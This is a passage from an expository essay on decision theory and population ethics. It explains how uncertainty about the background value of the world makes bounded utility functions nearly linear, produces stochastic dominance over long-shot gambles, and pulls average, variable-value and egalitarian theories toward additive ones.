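With the cap at 10^14 LE and a Laplace background centred on 10^15 with a scale of 10^14, the background has about a 1 in 16,000 chance of falling below the cap. Saving ten people raises expected utility by ten times that probability, and saving a trillion raises it by nearly a trillion times that probability. The ratio between the two gains is 0.995 of what it would be under risk neutrality.

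Her effective function still bends over larger stakes. Losing 9 × 10^14 LE would move the centre of her distribution back to the cap. She regards this loss as about 900 times worse than her current slope would imply, because it makes further losses much more likely to count. This is consistent with the inequality, under which a loss nine times the scale of the background could change the slope by a factor of up to e^9, about 8,000.

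Any increasing concave function is a mixture of hard caps at different levels, possibly with a straight line added. For a single cap, the absolute risk aversion of v is g/G, where G is the probability that the background is below the point in question. The largest value of g/G is therefore an upper bound on the absolute risk aversion of v for every increasing concave u. Mu and colleagues prove that it never exceeds the largest value of g'/g. The two are equal for a Laplace background, but for a Cauchy background the largest g/G is about 0.72/λ, while the largest g'/g is 1/λ. With a Cauchy background, an agent known to be risk-averse therefore needs somewhat less uncertainty for the same guarantee.

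With a Cauchy background, every option has an expected utility of minus infinity, because the capped function has no lower limit and the Cauchy distribution has a heavy left tail. The difference that saving ten people makes to utility still has a finite average, since it is always between zero and ten. The agent can compare options by averaging such differences, or she can adopt a lower limit on utility, which makes the expected utilities finite.

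### Why the exponential function seems to escape

The exponential function, 1 − exp(−x/k), appears to contradict the inequality. Its expected value with an uncertain background is

v(x) = 1 − M exp(−x/k), where M = E[exp(−B/k)]

Uncertainty multiplies every gain in utility by the same number M, just as a known background multiplies it by exp(−b/k). This leaves all rankings unchanged, and the absolute risk aversion of v is still 1/k. Pomatto and colleagues use the same factorisation to show that normal noise can't make every expected-utility maximiser prefer the option with the higher mean. Yet if the background is Laplace with a scale λ larger than k, the inequality implies that the absolute risk aversion of v is at most 1/λ, which is less than 1/k.

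This is because M is then infinite. The exponential function has an upper limit but no lower one, and it falls exponentially as total value becomes more negative. With a Laplace background, M contains the factor 1/(1 − λ²/k²), which is about 5 when λ is 0.9k, about 500 when λ is 0.999k, and grows without limit as λ approaches k. If λ is less than k, the inequality holds but is too weak to matter, because it allows an absolute risk aversion of up to 1/λ, which is more than the actual 1/k. Once λ reaches k, every option has an expected utility of minus infinity, so there is no effective utility function to straighten. Mu and colleagues make this point about agents with constant absolute risk aversion in general. Averaging differences helped with the hard cap, but it doesn't help here because the differences have infinite averages too.

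Giving the function a lower limit restores the result. Let utility be 1 − exp(−x/k) for positive totals and exp(x/k) − 1 for negative ones. A risk-neutral agent values saving a trillion people 10^11 times as much as saving ten. With k at 10^10 LE, the bounded agent's ratio is 0.9995 of that under a Laplace background of scale 10^15, but would be only 0.01 of it under a known positive background.

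Utility may reach its lower limit only at a very distant total. Pomatto and colleagues observe that any utility function agrees, over any finite interval, with one that has limits on both sides, so an agent's choices within that interval can't reveal whether her utility has limits. Suppose the exponential agent's utility stops falling only at −10^20 LE. With the same Laplace background, she too becomes nearly risk-neutral about a trillion lives. But almost the whole slope of v now comes from the possibility that the world contains about 10^20 LE of net suffering, which has a probability of around e^(−100,000) if the centre is 10^15. It is hard to believe that anyone's choices should depend on a part of her distribution that far into the tail. The mirror-image function gives a more credible reason for near-linearity, since it relies on totals close to zero, which are much less improbable on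 the same distribution.

Someone who wants to keep the exponential function, and with it the independence of her choices from the background, therefore has to believe that very bad worlds are extremely unlikely. Her probabilities for negative totals must fall by more than a factor of e for each k that the total drops. She could defend this by holding that total value can't be negative. M would then be finite, and no amount of uncertainty about how good the world is would change her rankings.

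### Not knowing how close the limit is

An agent with a bounded utility function can make choices without knowing how close the world already is to the limit. The function v already accounts for her uncertainty by averaging over all the backgrounds she thinks possible.

Using the slope at her best guess instead can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose an agent has the hyperbolic function x/(x + k), with k at 10^10. She is 99 per cent sure that the background is 10^15 LE and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is only 10^10. At her best guess, she is almost exactly risk-neutral about a trillion lives, with a ratio of 0.999. But her function is 2.5 billion times steeper at 10^10 than at 10^15, so the 1 per cent possibility accounts for nearly all of her expected gain in utility. Her actual ratio is 0.02, the same as if she were sure that the background was 10^10. Uncertainty makes her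 less risk-neutral here because it is split between two isolated points instead of spread smoothly over a wide range.

When the background is spread smoothly, most of the slope of v still comes from the steep parts of the utility curve. For the symmetric hyperbolic function and a Laplace background centred on 10^15 with a scale of 10^14, the agent gives a probability of less than one in a million to total value being within 10^12 LE of zero, but that possibility accounts for about 97 per cent of the slope. Her ranking of options is still nearly risk-neutral, with a ratio of at least 0.995, because the background density is nearly flat over that range.

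Her uncertainty also strengthens her reasons to give at all. If her own comfort counted separately from total value and she knew that the background was 10^15, she would give up her holiday only if that saved at least about 25 billion people. With the Laplace background, saving about 540 million is enough, but with a normal background of the same centre and a standard deviation of 10^14, she would still need to save about 24 billion. How much she should sacrifice can therefore depend on the shape of the tail at probabilities below one in a million, where she has little basis for preferring one distribution to another.

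Because the steep parts of the function have so much influence, Pascal's mugger can also succeed by claiming that the background is small, without offering a larger reward. Suppose the agent is sure that the background is 10^15, and he demands money that would otherwise save ten people. Saving them would add 10^-19 to her utility. Even an unlimited reward could add only 10^-5, so if she gives him one chance in 10^15 of being honest, his offer is worth at most 10^-20 and she refuses. He then claims that her evidence about the universe is fake, that it is in fact almost empty, and that he will fill it with happy people. If she gives this whole story one chance in 10^15, his offer is worth nearly 10^-15, ten thousand times the value of saving the ten people, and she pays. The decay-rate inequality doesn't cover this case, because the background depends on whether he is telling the truth. Since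 her utility is bounded, she still refuses if her credence in the story is below about 10^-19, however much he promises.

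## How background uncertainty produces stochastic dominance

Background uncertainty makes every increasing utility function closer to linear, so agents with quite different functions begin to rank options alike. One option stochastically dominates another when all agents with increasing utility functions prefer it. Economists and philosophers have proved theorems about how much background uncertainty this takes, and the theorems also apply to agents with bounded utility.

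### Agreement among all increasing functions

One option first-order stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. Tarsney illustrates this with two tickets on the toss of a fair coin. The Heads ticket pays $1 on heads and nothing on tails, while the Tails ticket pays $2 on tails and nothing on heads. The Heads ticket does better if the coin lands heads, but the Tails ticket still dominates, because both have an even chance of paying at least $1 and only the Tails ticket can pay $2. To prefer the Heads ticket, an agent would have to care which face of the coin she wins on. If she doesn't, she can imagine the Tails ticket paying its $2 on heads instead, which makes it better than the Heads ticket on heads and equal to it on tails.

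Option A stochastically dominates option B exactly when every agent with a strictly increasing utility function prefers A. *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024), a set of lecture notes, starts from this agreement and derives the condition on probabilities, which is that A is at least as likely as B to reach every level of outcome and more likely to reach some. The two conditions are equivalent because an increasing function is a stack of steps, and an option's expected utility is the sum of each step's height multiplied by the probability of reaching it. If A meets the condition on probabilities, no term in the sum is smaller for A, and some are larger. If B is more likely than A to reach some level, a function that rises steeply around that level and hardly at all elsewhere gives B the higher expected utility, so not every agent prefers A.

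This argument still holds if every function in it is bounded. So if a long shot dominates a sure thing, an agent can't justify choosing the sure thing by lowering the ceiling on her utility, shrinking its scale or adopting a different increasing utility function. If the long shot doesn't dominate, some bounded increasing utility function favours the sure thing.

The rule against choosing a stochastically dominated option is one of the least controversial principles in decision theory. Tarsney argues that whatever feature might recommend the dominated option, the other option is at least as likely to be at least that good. Theories that give up one or more of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, such as the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, still obey the rule. The original version of prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose, violated it and was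 replaced, largely for that reason, by a version that obeys it.

In isolation, long shots almost never dominate. Saving 100 lives for certain produces at least 100 LE, while the one-in-a-billion chance of 10^52 lives almost certainly produces nothing. But an agent who cares about total value is choosing between two distributions of the total, both of which include the background.

### A small example, and why a limited background fails

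Mao, Wang and Zhao give a small example in *Characterizing Fractional Degree Stochastic Dominance by Invariance Laws*. X is equally likely to yield 1, 2 or 5, and Y is equally likely to yield 0, 3 or 4. X has the higher mean, but Y is more likely to yield at least 3, so neither stochastically dominates the other. If we add an independent background that is equally likely to be 0 or 2, X's total is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 7, and Y's is equally likely to be 0, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. X now dominates because each of its totals, compared in order, is at least as large as the corresponding total for Y, and two are larger.

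In this example, X is more likely to reach 1, Y is more likely to reach 3, and X is more likely to reach 5. Noise confined to a limited range can remove the middle stretch where Y is ahead. With the sure thing and the long shot, the advantage switches only once. The sure thing is more likely to reach every level up to 100 LE, and the long shot is more likely to reach every level above that. Mao and colleagues prove that noise confined to a limited range can't create dominance when there is only one switch. If the lowest possible background is m, the sure thing guarantees a total of at least m + 100 and the long shot doesn't. The long shot can therefore dominate only if there is no limit to how low the background might be.

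Mao and colleagues also compared US value mutual funds active between 2014 and 2024 with the Dow Jones index, using dominance rules that require agreement only among a narrower class of investors. A noticeable number of funds dominated the index only when the comparison included background risk.

### A higher mean is enough for some background

Pomatto and colleagues prove that if option X has a higher expected value than option Y, there is some independent background Z such that X + Z dominates Y + Z. The converse also holds, so no independent background can make an option with a lower expected value dominate.

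The idea behind the proof uses cumulative distributions. Let F_X(t) be the probability that X yields at most t. The difference between two means equals the area between their cumulative distributions:

E[X] − E[Y] = ∫ (F_Y(t) − F_X(t)) dt

If X has the higher mean, this integral is positive, although F_Y may lie below F_X in places. If the background has density f, the corresponding difference at a total of s is

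F_{Y+Z}(s) − F_{X+Z}(s) = ∫ (F_Y(t) − F_X(t)) f(s − t) dt

X + Z dominates if this is never negative and is positive for some s. The second integral differs from the first only in weighting each part of the area by the density. If f were constant, the second integral would be a fixed positive multiple of the first, and so positive at every s. No probability density is constant over the whole line, but one that is nearly flat around s still makes the integral positive at that s. It is harder to keep the integral from going negative in the tails, where the density has to fall.

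Pomatto and colleagues start with a wide normal distribution, which makes the integral positive in the middle but leaves small violations further out. With a small probability, they add a second noise term shaped to cover those violations. This term leaves smaller violations, which a third term covers, and so on. The resulting noise is a normal variable plus a random number of extra terms, usually none.

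With some backgrounds of this form, accepting an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10 stochastically dominates refusing it. One such background puts 99 per cent of its probability on a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $3,500, and has an overall standard deviation of $3,525. The probability of the extra terms can be arbitrarily small if the normal part is wide enough. Two backgrounds that assign almost the same probability to every event can therefore differ in whether they produce dominance.

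The noise in this theorem depends on the two options, but Pomatto and colleagues also construct a single background that works for every pair of gambles with payoffs between −M and M and means at least d apart. For payoffs between −$10 and $10 and means at least $1 apart, a standard deviation of $3,000 is enough. The required spread grows roughly in proportion to M²/d, so no single background of this kind covers arbitrarily small differences in means.

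When two options have the same mean but different variances, there is some background uncertainty under which every risk-averse agent prefers the one with the lower variance. *Moment inequalities for higher-order (inverse) stochastic dominance* (2026) extends this line of work to higher orders of dominance, which require agreement only among narrower classes of agents.

### How much background a given gamble needs

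Mu and colleagues replace the tailor-made background with a condition that any background can meet. They compare the background's exponential size, S, which is 1 divided by the fastest proportional rise in its density, with a measure of the gamble's riskiness that Robert Aumann and Roberto Serrano proposed in 2008. For a gamble X with a positive mean and some chance of a loss, the riskiness R is the positive number that solves

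E[exp(−X/R)] = 1

An agent with exponential utility and an absolute risk aversion of 1/R is indifferent between taking and declining the gamble. A riskier gamble has a larger R, because only less risk-averse agents accept it. For an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10, R is about $110. Multiplying all payoffs by ten multiplies R by ten.

Mu and colleagues prove that accepting a gamble with a positive mean is dominant whenever its riskiness is no greater than the exponential size of the background. The table shows how large the background's standard deviation must be to meet this condition for two even-odds bets.

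| Bet | Laplace background | Logistic background | Normal background, wealth can't fall below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win $11 or lose $10 | $156 | $200 | $3,319 |
| Win $110 or lose $100 | $1,557 | $1,997 | $10,498 |

The logistic distribution is bell-shaped like the normal, but its tails fall more slowly, at an exponential rate. The last column assumes that mean wealth is $100,000 and that a person can't lose more than she has, which matters when the tails are thin.

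The theorem follows from the curvature bound on effective utility. For any increasing u with a finite average, the effective function v has an absolute risk aversion of at most 1/S at every point. An agent with an exponential utility function whose absolute risk aversion is exactly 1/S everywhere is therefore at least as risk-averse as an agent with utility v. Pratt proved that if one agent is at least as risk-averse as another at every point, the second accepts any gamble that the first accepts. The exponential agent accepts X exactly when R is at most S. In that case, every agent with an increasing function and this background also accepts X, which is what dominance means.

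Pratt's step is short enough to give. Since v is nowhere more risk-averse than the exponential function e(x) = −exp(−x/S), it is a convex increasing function of e, say v = φ(e). For a convex function, the average of φ is at least φ of the average, so

E[v(X)] = E[φ(e(X))] ≥ φ(E[e(X)]) ≥ φ(e(0)) = v(0)

The last inequality holds because the exponential agent accepts the gamble. Applying the argument to functions with a single step is enough to establish dominance and avoids any trouble with infinite averages.

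Near-linearity and dominance therefore express the same fact, the first for one agent and the second for all such agents. The background limits how much each agent's effective utility function can bend. A gamble's riskiness measures how much bending it would take for an agent to refuse the gamble despite its favorable mean. If the background rules out that much bending, no such agent refuses.

The derivation depends only on how fast the density rises, so for a gamble to dominate a sure amount, only the background's left tail has to be heavy. The right tail matters when the safer option has the higher mean. For example, saving two lives for certain has a higher mean than a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 1,000, which saves one life on average. An agent whose utility rises steeply at some very high total might still take the gamble. But with a Laplace background, the sure two lives dominate once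 the background's scale is above about 800 LE.

### Tarsney's theorems and the Basic Gamble

Tarsney independently reached similar results and stated them for any two options with finitely many payoffs. Ignoring the background, let Δ(x) be the probability that the first option yields at least x, minus the probability that the second does. The first option's expected upside is the total area between Δ and zero where Δ is positive, and its expected downside is the total area where Δ is negative. The difference in expected value is the upside minus the downside.

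In the Sufficiency Theorem, the first option dominates if the ratio of its upside to its downside is greater than the largest factor by which the background density changes over any interval as long as the payoff range. This also follows from near-linearity. An agent with effective function v gains ∫ v'(x)Δ(x) dx from choosing the first option. The slope v' varies over the payoff range by at most that factor, so if the ratio is greater, every agent gains. Widening a background whose decay rate is finite brings the factor down towards 1, so the ranking by dominance approaches the ranking by expected value.

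Tarsney's example is the Basic Gamble, an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death, compared with doing nothing. The gamble lifts the total to at least x if it saves two lives and the background falls short of x by no more than 2. It drops the total below x if it causes a death and the background exceeds x by less than 1. The expected upside is 1 and the expected downside is 0.5, so the Sufficiency Theorem applies if the background's density never changes by more than a factor of 2 over three LE. A Laplace background with a scale above about 4.3 LE meets this condition. The gamble's riskiness is about 2.1 LE, so by the theorem of Mu and colleagues, half as much uncertainty is enough.

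Tarsney varies the gamble to see how closely dominance follows expected value. It still has a 0.5 probability of causing one death, but now it saves two lives with probability p and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is positive when p is above 0.25. The background is a Laplace distribution centred on zero with a scale of about 167 LE, which gives a 95 per cent chance of lying between −500 and 500 LE. Tarsney regards this as far too narrow for an agent who cares about the whole world and chose it to show how little uncertainty the result needs. The gamble is dominant when p is above about 0.25226.

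He then makes the gamble more like Pascal's mugging by raising the prize to 2,000 lives. The gamble's expected value is now positive when p is above 0.00025, but it isn't dominant until p is above about 0.0030047, which is about twelve times as high.

The next table adds two intermediate prizes. For each prize, it gives the probability of success that the boldest and the most cautious agents require before they accept the gamble, among all agents with increasing utility functions and this background. The gamble dominates doing nothing if its probability of success is above the higher figure, because everyone accepts it, and doing nothing dominates if the probability is below the lower figure, because everyone refuses.

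| Lives saved if the gamble succeeds | Boldest agents | Risk-neutral agent | Most cautious agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2478 | 0.25 | 0.2523 |
| 20 | 0.0235 | 0.025 | 0.0266 |
| 200 | 0.0013 | 0.0025 | 0.0043 |
| 2,000 | 2 × 10^-8 | 0.00025 | 0.0030 |

The most cautious agents are those whose utility rises only at totals far below the centre. When a Laplace background falls short of such a total, the average shortfall equals the scale of the distribution, here about 167 LE. A prize of two lives counts nearly in full because it almost never exceeds the shortfall, but a prize of 2,000 lives almost always does, so it counts as only about 167 lives. The 0.5 probability of causing a death is an expected loss of about half a life, so p has to be about 0.5/167, or 0.003, and a larger prize would barely lower it.

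The curvature bound leads to the same conclusion. With this background, the slope of the effective function can change by at most about 2 per cent over a range of three LE, but by a factor of about 160,000 over 2,001 LE.

By Tarsney's Necessity Theorem, one option dominates another only if the largest value of Δ is greater than the most that the first option's downside reduces the chance of reaching any total, once the background is included. In the modified gamble, the largest value of Δ is p. The downside is a 0.5 chance of causing a death, which reduces the chance of reaching a given total only when the background lies within a particular interval one LE long. For the likeliest such interval, the reduction is about 0.0015. If p is below that, the gamble can't dominate even if it would save an unlimited number of lives. The theorem gives only a necessary condition, and the true threshold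 for an unlimited prize is about twice as high.

The threshold applies to the probability of success, not the size of the prize, so a mugger can't overcome it by promising more. A wider background lowers the threshold because less of the distribution then lies within any one LE. For a choice between a sure thing and a long shot, Tarsney puts the threshold at roughly the size of the sure thing divided by the background's interquartile range.

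Heavier tails alone do not make the theorems stronger. Tarsney repeats the calculation with a Cauchy background that has the same 95 per cent interval as the Laplace background, and the thresholds rise to about 0.2597 for the prize of two lives and 0.0095 for the prize of 2,000. Because the Cauchy distribution has heavier tails, it has to be more concentrated in the middle to have the same 95 per cent interval. Its interquartile range is about 79 LE, compared with 231 for the Laplace.

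### Gambles that no background settles

Each of these theorems starts from a particular gamble and specifies how much background it needs to be dominant. No single background makes every gamble with a positive mean dominant. Mu and colleagues show that their bound is tight, so for any background and any level of riskiness above the background's exponential size, there is a gamble with a positive mean that is no riskier than that level and isn't dominant. The exponential size is always finite, because an infinite one would require a density that never rises, and a probability density over the whole line must rise somewhere.

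An agent with bounded utility therefore keeps some freedom of choice at every finite level of uncertainty, and how much depends on the size of the prize. With Tarsney's background, almost none remains when the prize is two lives. When the prize is 2,000 lives, agents can disagree about whether to take the gamble if its probability of success is between one in 50 million and three in 1,000.

Tarsney goes further and proposes dominance as a complete theory of rational choice, on which an option is permissible if and only if no alternative dominates it. On this view, anyone may take or refuse any gamble within the contested range. Expected utility theory with a bounded function is more restrictive, because an agent can choose her function freely but must then apply it to every decision. If she turns down 2,000 lives at a probability of 0.002 because her utility rises mainly at low totals, she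 can't accept a similar gamble at 0.001 by appealing to a function that rises at high totals.

### Thin tails

The theorems also require the background's tails to be at least as heavy as exponential. Under a normal background, some favourable gambles are always not stochastically dominant, because an agent with exponential utility makes the same choices with or without that background and so still rejects some favourable gambles.

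In practice this failure can be very remote. Suppose the original Basic Gamble, with its even chance of saving two lives, is added to a normal background centred on zero with the same 95 per cent interval of −500 to 500 LE. The gamble raises the chance of reaching every total down to about 31,000 LE below the centre, which is more than 120 standard deviations away. It lowers the chance only below that point, and the probability that the background is that low is around e^(−7,500). An agent who refuses the gamble must therefore base her refusal almost entirely on possibilities that she is almost certain are not real.

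Mu and colleagues give a way to exclude such agents. If wealth can't fall below some floor, only levels above the floor count, so a wide enough normal distribution is sufficient for any given favourable gamble. The moral counterpart is a utility function that is flat below some very bad total. Every agent whose function is flat below −31,000 LE and increasing above it must accept the Basic Gamble with this normal background. But like a hard cap, such a function leaves an agent indifferent to enormous losses.

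The exclusion is harder to defend for gambles with a lower chance of success. If the Basic Gamble is replaced with a version that saves 2,000 lives with probability 0.003, and the normal background is kept, an agent whose utility has a single step only 500 LE below the centre refuses, and her refusal does not depend on impossible worlds. The background has a 2.5 per cent chance of being below that step, so the gamble helps her with a probability of less than 0.0001. The background has about a 1 in 4,400 chance of lying within one LE above the step, so the gamble harms her with a probability of more than 0.0001.

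### People who ignore their own background

If these theorems describe rational choice, people should accept almost any small favourable bet, because nearly everyone is uncertain about their future wealth, but many people refuse such bets. Mu and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Nicholas Barberis, Ming Huang and Richard Thaler of US bank clients with a median wealth above $10 million. In that study, 71 per cent turned down a hypothetical bet with an even chance of winning $550 or losing $500.

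This bet becomes dominant with a standard deviation of $7,785 on a Laplace background, or $9,984 on a logistic one. Someone with only $100,000 in an S&P 500 index fund faces a standard deviation of about $15,000 over a year. Unless these clients' wealth was much more certain than that, refusing the bet gave them a worse distribution of total wealth.

Unusual attitudes to risk can't explain the refusals, because the result covers every preference that respects dominance. Cumulative prospect theory includes loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, which is a common explanation for turning down small bets. Mu and colleagues calculate that a person who follows this theory, with Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1992 parameter estimates, would accept the $550 bet with a Laplace background of only $3,058. They conclude that people with realistic background risk can't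 simultaneously be averse to small gambles, respect dominance, and take their background into account.

Mu and colleagues doubt the third claim. People seem to judge a bet by itself instead of adding it to everything else they own, which economists call narrow framing. The bank clients' answers fit this explanation but do not establish it, since the bet was hypothetical and some clients may have been willing to choose a dominated option. The economist Matthew Rabin had already shown that expected utility theory can't explain such caution without absurd consequences. Under that theory, a risk-averse person who turns down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 at every level of wealth below $300,000 must also, if she has less than $290,000, refuse an even chance of winning $12 million or losing $2,000. Rabin's argument requires her to refuse the small bet over a wide range of wealth,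 but with a known and sufficiently large background risk, a single refusal shows that she either frames narrowly or violates dominance.

A donor frames narrowly in the same sense if she applies a bounded function only to the number of lives her own gift might save. Mu and colleagues cite a result of Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker that narrow framers make choices that are dominated in combination unless their absolute risk aversion is constant. An agent with exponential utility avoids this because her ranking of options does not depend on what she adds them to.

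The exponential agent avoids this only while the risks around her have thin enough tails. Pomatto and colleagues consider any rule that assigns a finite value to every gamble with finite moments, values a sure gain of 1 at 1, never ranks a gamble above one that dominates it, and adds the values of independent gambles. They prove that the only such rule is expected value. If X has a higher mean than Y, some independent Z makes X + Z dominate Y + Z. The rule must then value X + Z at least as highly as Y + Z, and subtracting the value of Z from both shows that it values X at least as highly as Y. The exponential agent's valuations also add across independent gambles, but she values some gambles with finite moments at minus infinity because their tails are too heavy. Anyone who wants to judge options one at a time, and to give every gamble with finite moments a finite value, must therefore be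 risk-neutral or sometimes prefer a dominated option.

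## Large background populations and theories on which value does not simply add up

So far, the value of a world has been a sum of life equivalents, and utility has been a curved function of that sum. Some philosophers deny that value is a sum. Average utilitarians, for example, judge a world by the average welfare of everyone in it. Even without a bounded utility function, they can turn down a gamble with a small chance of a vast future, because on their view a larger population is no better in itself. The background population is the people and animals who will exist whichever option the agent takes. Tarsney and Thomas prove that when it is large enough, many non-additive theories rank options almost exactly as some additive theory does. This removes much of the average utilitarian's freedom to turn down such gambles.

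An additive theory gives each life a value that depends only on the welfare of the person living it, and adds these values up. Welfare here is lifetime well-being in LE, so a typical happy life has welfare 1 and a life that is neither good nor bad has welfare 0. A total utilitarian counts a life at welfare w as w. A critical-level utilitarian counts it as w − c, so adding a life improves the world only if its welfare is above the fixed level c. A prioritarian counts it as f(w), where f is increasing and concave, so a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off.

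### Average welfare with a large background

In Tarsney and Thomas's example, 10^10 people exist, all with a welfare of 1. An agent can either raise them all to 2 or create n new people with a welfare of 1.5. A total utilitarian creates the new people if n is above about 6.7 billion. If nobody else exists, an average utilitarian raises the existing people however large n is, because that brings the average to 2, while creating new people leaves it below 1.5.

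Now suppose that N people with average welfare m exist whatever the agent does. Adding n people at welfare w changes the average by

(Nm + nw)/(N + n) − m = n(w − m)/(N + n)

If N is much larger than n, the denominator is close to N for every option, so it cancels out of any comparison. This leaves n(w − m), which is the value a critical-level utilitarian with critical level m gives to the same n lives.

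The factor n/(N + n) is the hyperbolic function again, with the size of the background population as its scale. The value of adding n people at welfare w is therefore bounded above by w − m, but a larger background always makes it closer to linear in n. Under average utilitarianism, n new people have N/(N + n) of their linear value, so the background must be 99 times as large as the added group for this fraction to reach 99 per cent.

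The table sets n at 10^12 and gives the value of creating the new people as a multiple of the value of raising the existing ones. Under total utilitarianism, this multiple would be 150.

| Size of the background population | Background average 0 | Background average 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10^11 | 14 | −4.1 |
| 10^13 | 136 | −45 |
| 10^15 | 149.8 | −49.9 |

Tarsney and Thomas also work out how large the background must be for a given pair of options. Suppose one option adds x people with a critical-level value of V, and the other adds y people with a lower critical-level value of W. The average utilitarian prefers the first if V/(N + x) is greater than W/(N + y), which holds whenever

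N > (xW − yV)/(V − W)

For the choice in the table, a background of about 3.4 billion people with average welfare 0 is enough, which is fewer people than the present generation. The background must be larger when the options are closer in value. To prefer 1.6 trillion new people at welfare 1 to a trillion at 1.5, she needs a background of more than 8 trillion people.

The agreement extends to gambles, because the relative sizes of the differences in value converge as well as their order. If the background is certain to be large enough, maximising expected average welfare leads to the same choice between two gambles as maximising expected critical-level value, unless the gambles have equal expected critical-level value.

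### Limits on the value of population size

Variable value views, which the philosopher Thomas Hurka introduced in 1983, fall between the total and average views. On these views, extra people matter a great deal when there are few people and hardly at all when there are many. In the simplest version, the value of a world is its average welfare multiplied by a function g of its population size, where g is concave, never falls and has an upper limit. Tarsney and Thomas prove that these views also tend to critical-level utilitarianism as the background population grows, with the background's average welfare as the critical level.

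This happens because g levels off. For example, if g(n) is n/(n + k), the value of a world is its total welfare divided by the sum of its size and k. Adding people to a background of N people with average welfare m then improves the world only if the added people's welfare is above mN/(N + k). If k is 10^11 and m is 2, a background of 10^10 people gives a critical level of about 0.18, so adding people with welfare 1.5 is good. With 10^13 people in the background, the critical level is about 1.98, so adding them is bad. The change from good to bad happens when the background reaches 3 × 10^11 people.

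Tarsney and Thomas give no general size threshold for variable value views, because g can level off at an arbitrarily large population. So for a background of any size, some view of this type agrees closely with total utilitarianism.

### Theories that care about equality

Some egalitarians judge a world by its total or average welfare minus a penalty for inequality. Suppose the penalty per person depends only on the share of the population at each welfare level. Adding a few people to a huge population barely shifts the shares, so the penalty changes almost in proportion to the number added, just as a smooth utility function is almost straight over a short stretch. Each new life then contributes an amount that depends on its own welfare and on the background distribution. Tarsney and Thomas prove that these theories converge to an additive theory as the background population grows. If raising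 someone's welfare always improves the world, and transfers from better-off to worse-off people never make it worse, then in the limit a life's contribution never falls as its welfare rises, and equal gains in welfare add no more at higher levels than at lower ones. For the specific egalitarian theories they examine, the limit is prioritarianism.

One of these theories subtracts from total welfare a penalty equal to the size of the population, times the average gap in welfare between two people picked at random, times a constant α below one half. In the limit, an extra LE for someone at welfare w counts as

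1 + 2α × (share of the background above w − share below w)

Suppose α is a quarter, and half the background is at welfare 0 and half at 10. An extra LE then counts as 1.5 for someone below 0, 1 for someone between 0 and 10, and 0.5 for someone above 10. If the two halves are instead at 100 and 110, an extra LE counts as 1.5 for everyone below 100. The agent no longer cares whether a benefit goes to someone at 0 or someone at 10, because almost all the inequality she measures is between them and the background.

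Not every egalitarian theory depends on the background in this way. For example, a theory might apply a concave function to each person's welfare, average the results, and convert the average back into welfare. In the limit of a large background population, this theory becomes prioritarian, with weights that come from the same function, and the background determines only the critical level.

Rank-discounted theories multiply each person's welfare by a weight that is smaller the higher the person ranks, counting from the worst off. If the weights fall towards a positive floor, these theories tend to total utilitarianism, provided that nobody the agent affects is worse off than the worst-off person in the background. If the weights shrink by a constant factor at each rank, they tend to no additive theory that ranks higher welfare above lower. Suppose the factor is 0.99 and the agent can either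 raise one person from 98 to 99 or raise another from 99 to 1,000. If nobody else exists, she chooses the second. If there are also 1,140 people at welfare 100, she chooses the first, because the second person would rank above all of them and the gain above 100 would get almost no weight. As with the Gaussian utility function, a larger background makes her more extreme.

### The background sets the weights

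In the right-hand column of the table, the average utilitarian's ranking is also nearly linear in the number of new people, but each of them counts against the option. The large background makes the ranking nearly linear, and its average welfare determines whether adding people is better or worse. If that average is 2, creating a trillion people with lives 50% better than a typical happy one is worse than creating a billion people in misery, with a welfare of −100 each. Tarsney and Thomas call this kind of result Strong Sadistic Addition. If the average is 0, the same agent accepts Repugnant Addition, which means that for any number of excellent lives, she would rather add some larger number of barely good ones. An additive theory of the kinds described above has to accept only one of the corresponding conclusions, because its critical level is fixed.

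An agent with a bounded function of a single total also accepts Repugnant Addition, because enough barely good lives add up to more than any given number of excellent ones. But she never accepts Strong Sadistic Addition, because adding a good life always increases the total. A large background lowers the slope of her function equally for every good, so it can change how she compares gambles but not how she ranks outcomes she is certain of.

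Dependence on the background also makes an agent open to manipulation. Tarsney and Thomas imagine average utilitarians in the Milky Way and total utilitarians in the Andromeda galaxy who can communicate but not otherwise interact. The Andromedans create an astronomical number of small animals with welfare near zero and send proof. With the average now near zero, the average utilitarians begin to act as total utilitarians would. Tarsney and Thomas consider this unwelcome but not a weighty objection, since nearly every agent can be exploited in some way.

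### The value of preventing an existential catastrophe

Tarsney and Thomas ask how much welfare an average utilitarian would have the present generation give up to make an existential catastrophe less likely. In their illustration, 10^10 people are alive now with a welfare of 1, and 10^17 people with a welfare of 2 will live later if there is no catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is 0.5 and the background average is 0. The next table converts their results into the total sacrifice an average utilitarian would accept to cut the risk by one in a billion.

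| Background population | Largest acceptable sacrifice (LE) |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| 10^13 | 40,000 |
| 10^20 | 200 million |
| Critical-level utilitarian, any background | 200 million |

With no background, she would rather save 100 lives for certain. With 10^13 people in the background, she would rather reduce the risk, even though the future population is still 10,000 times larger than the background. If there is no catastrophe, the future population brings the average close to 2 whatever the present generation gives up. If there is one, the average is close to 0, and the present generation's sacrifice hardly changes it because they are only a thousandth of everyone. A larger background therefore makes the sacrifice matter less without reducing the benefit of survival. That benefit doesn't yet depend on the size of the future, so the first two rows would be almost the same with 10^52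 future people.

In the third row, the background is a thousand times larger than the future population and dilutes the sacrifice and the benefit equally, so her answer is proportional to the number of future people. She treats the catastrophe as an additive theory does only if the background is much larger than the population that might live later. Tarsney and Thomas are confident that the real background is at least several orders of magnitude larger than the present human population, but much less confident that it is larger than the potential future population.

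These results assume that she maximises expected average welfare. Average utilitarians have no widely accepted rule for choosing under risk, but Tarsney and Thomas report that the same broad pattern appears if she instead divides expected total welfare by expected population size.

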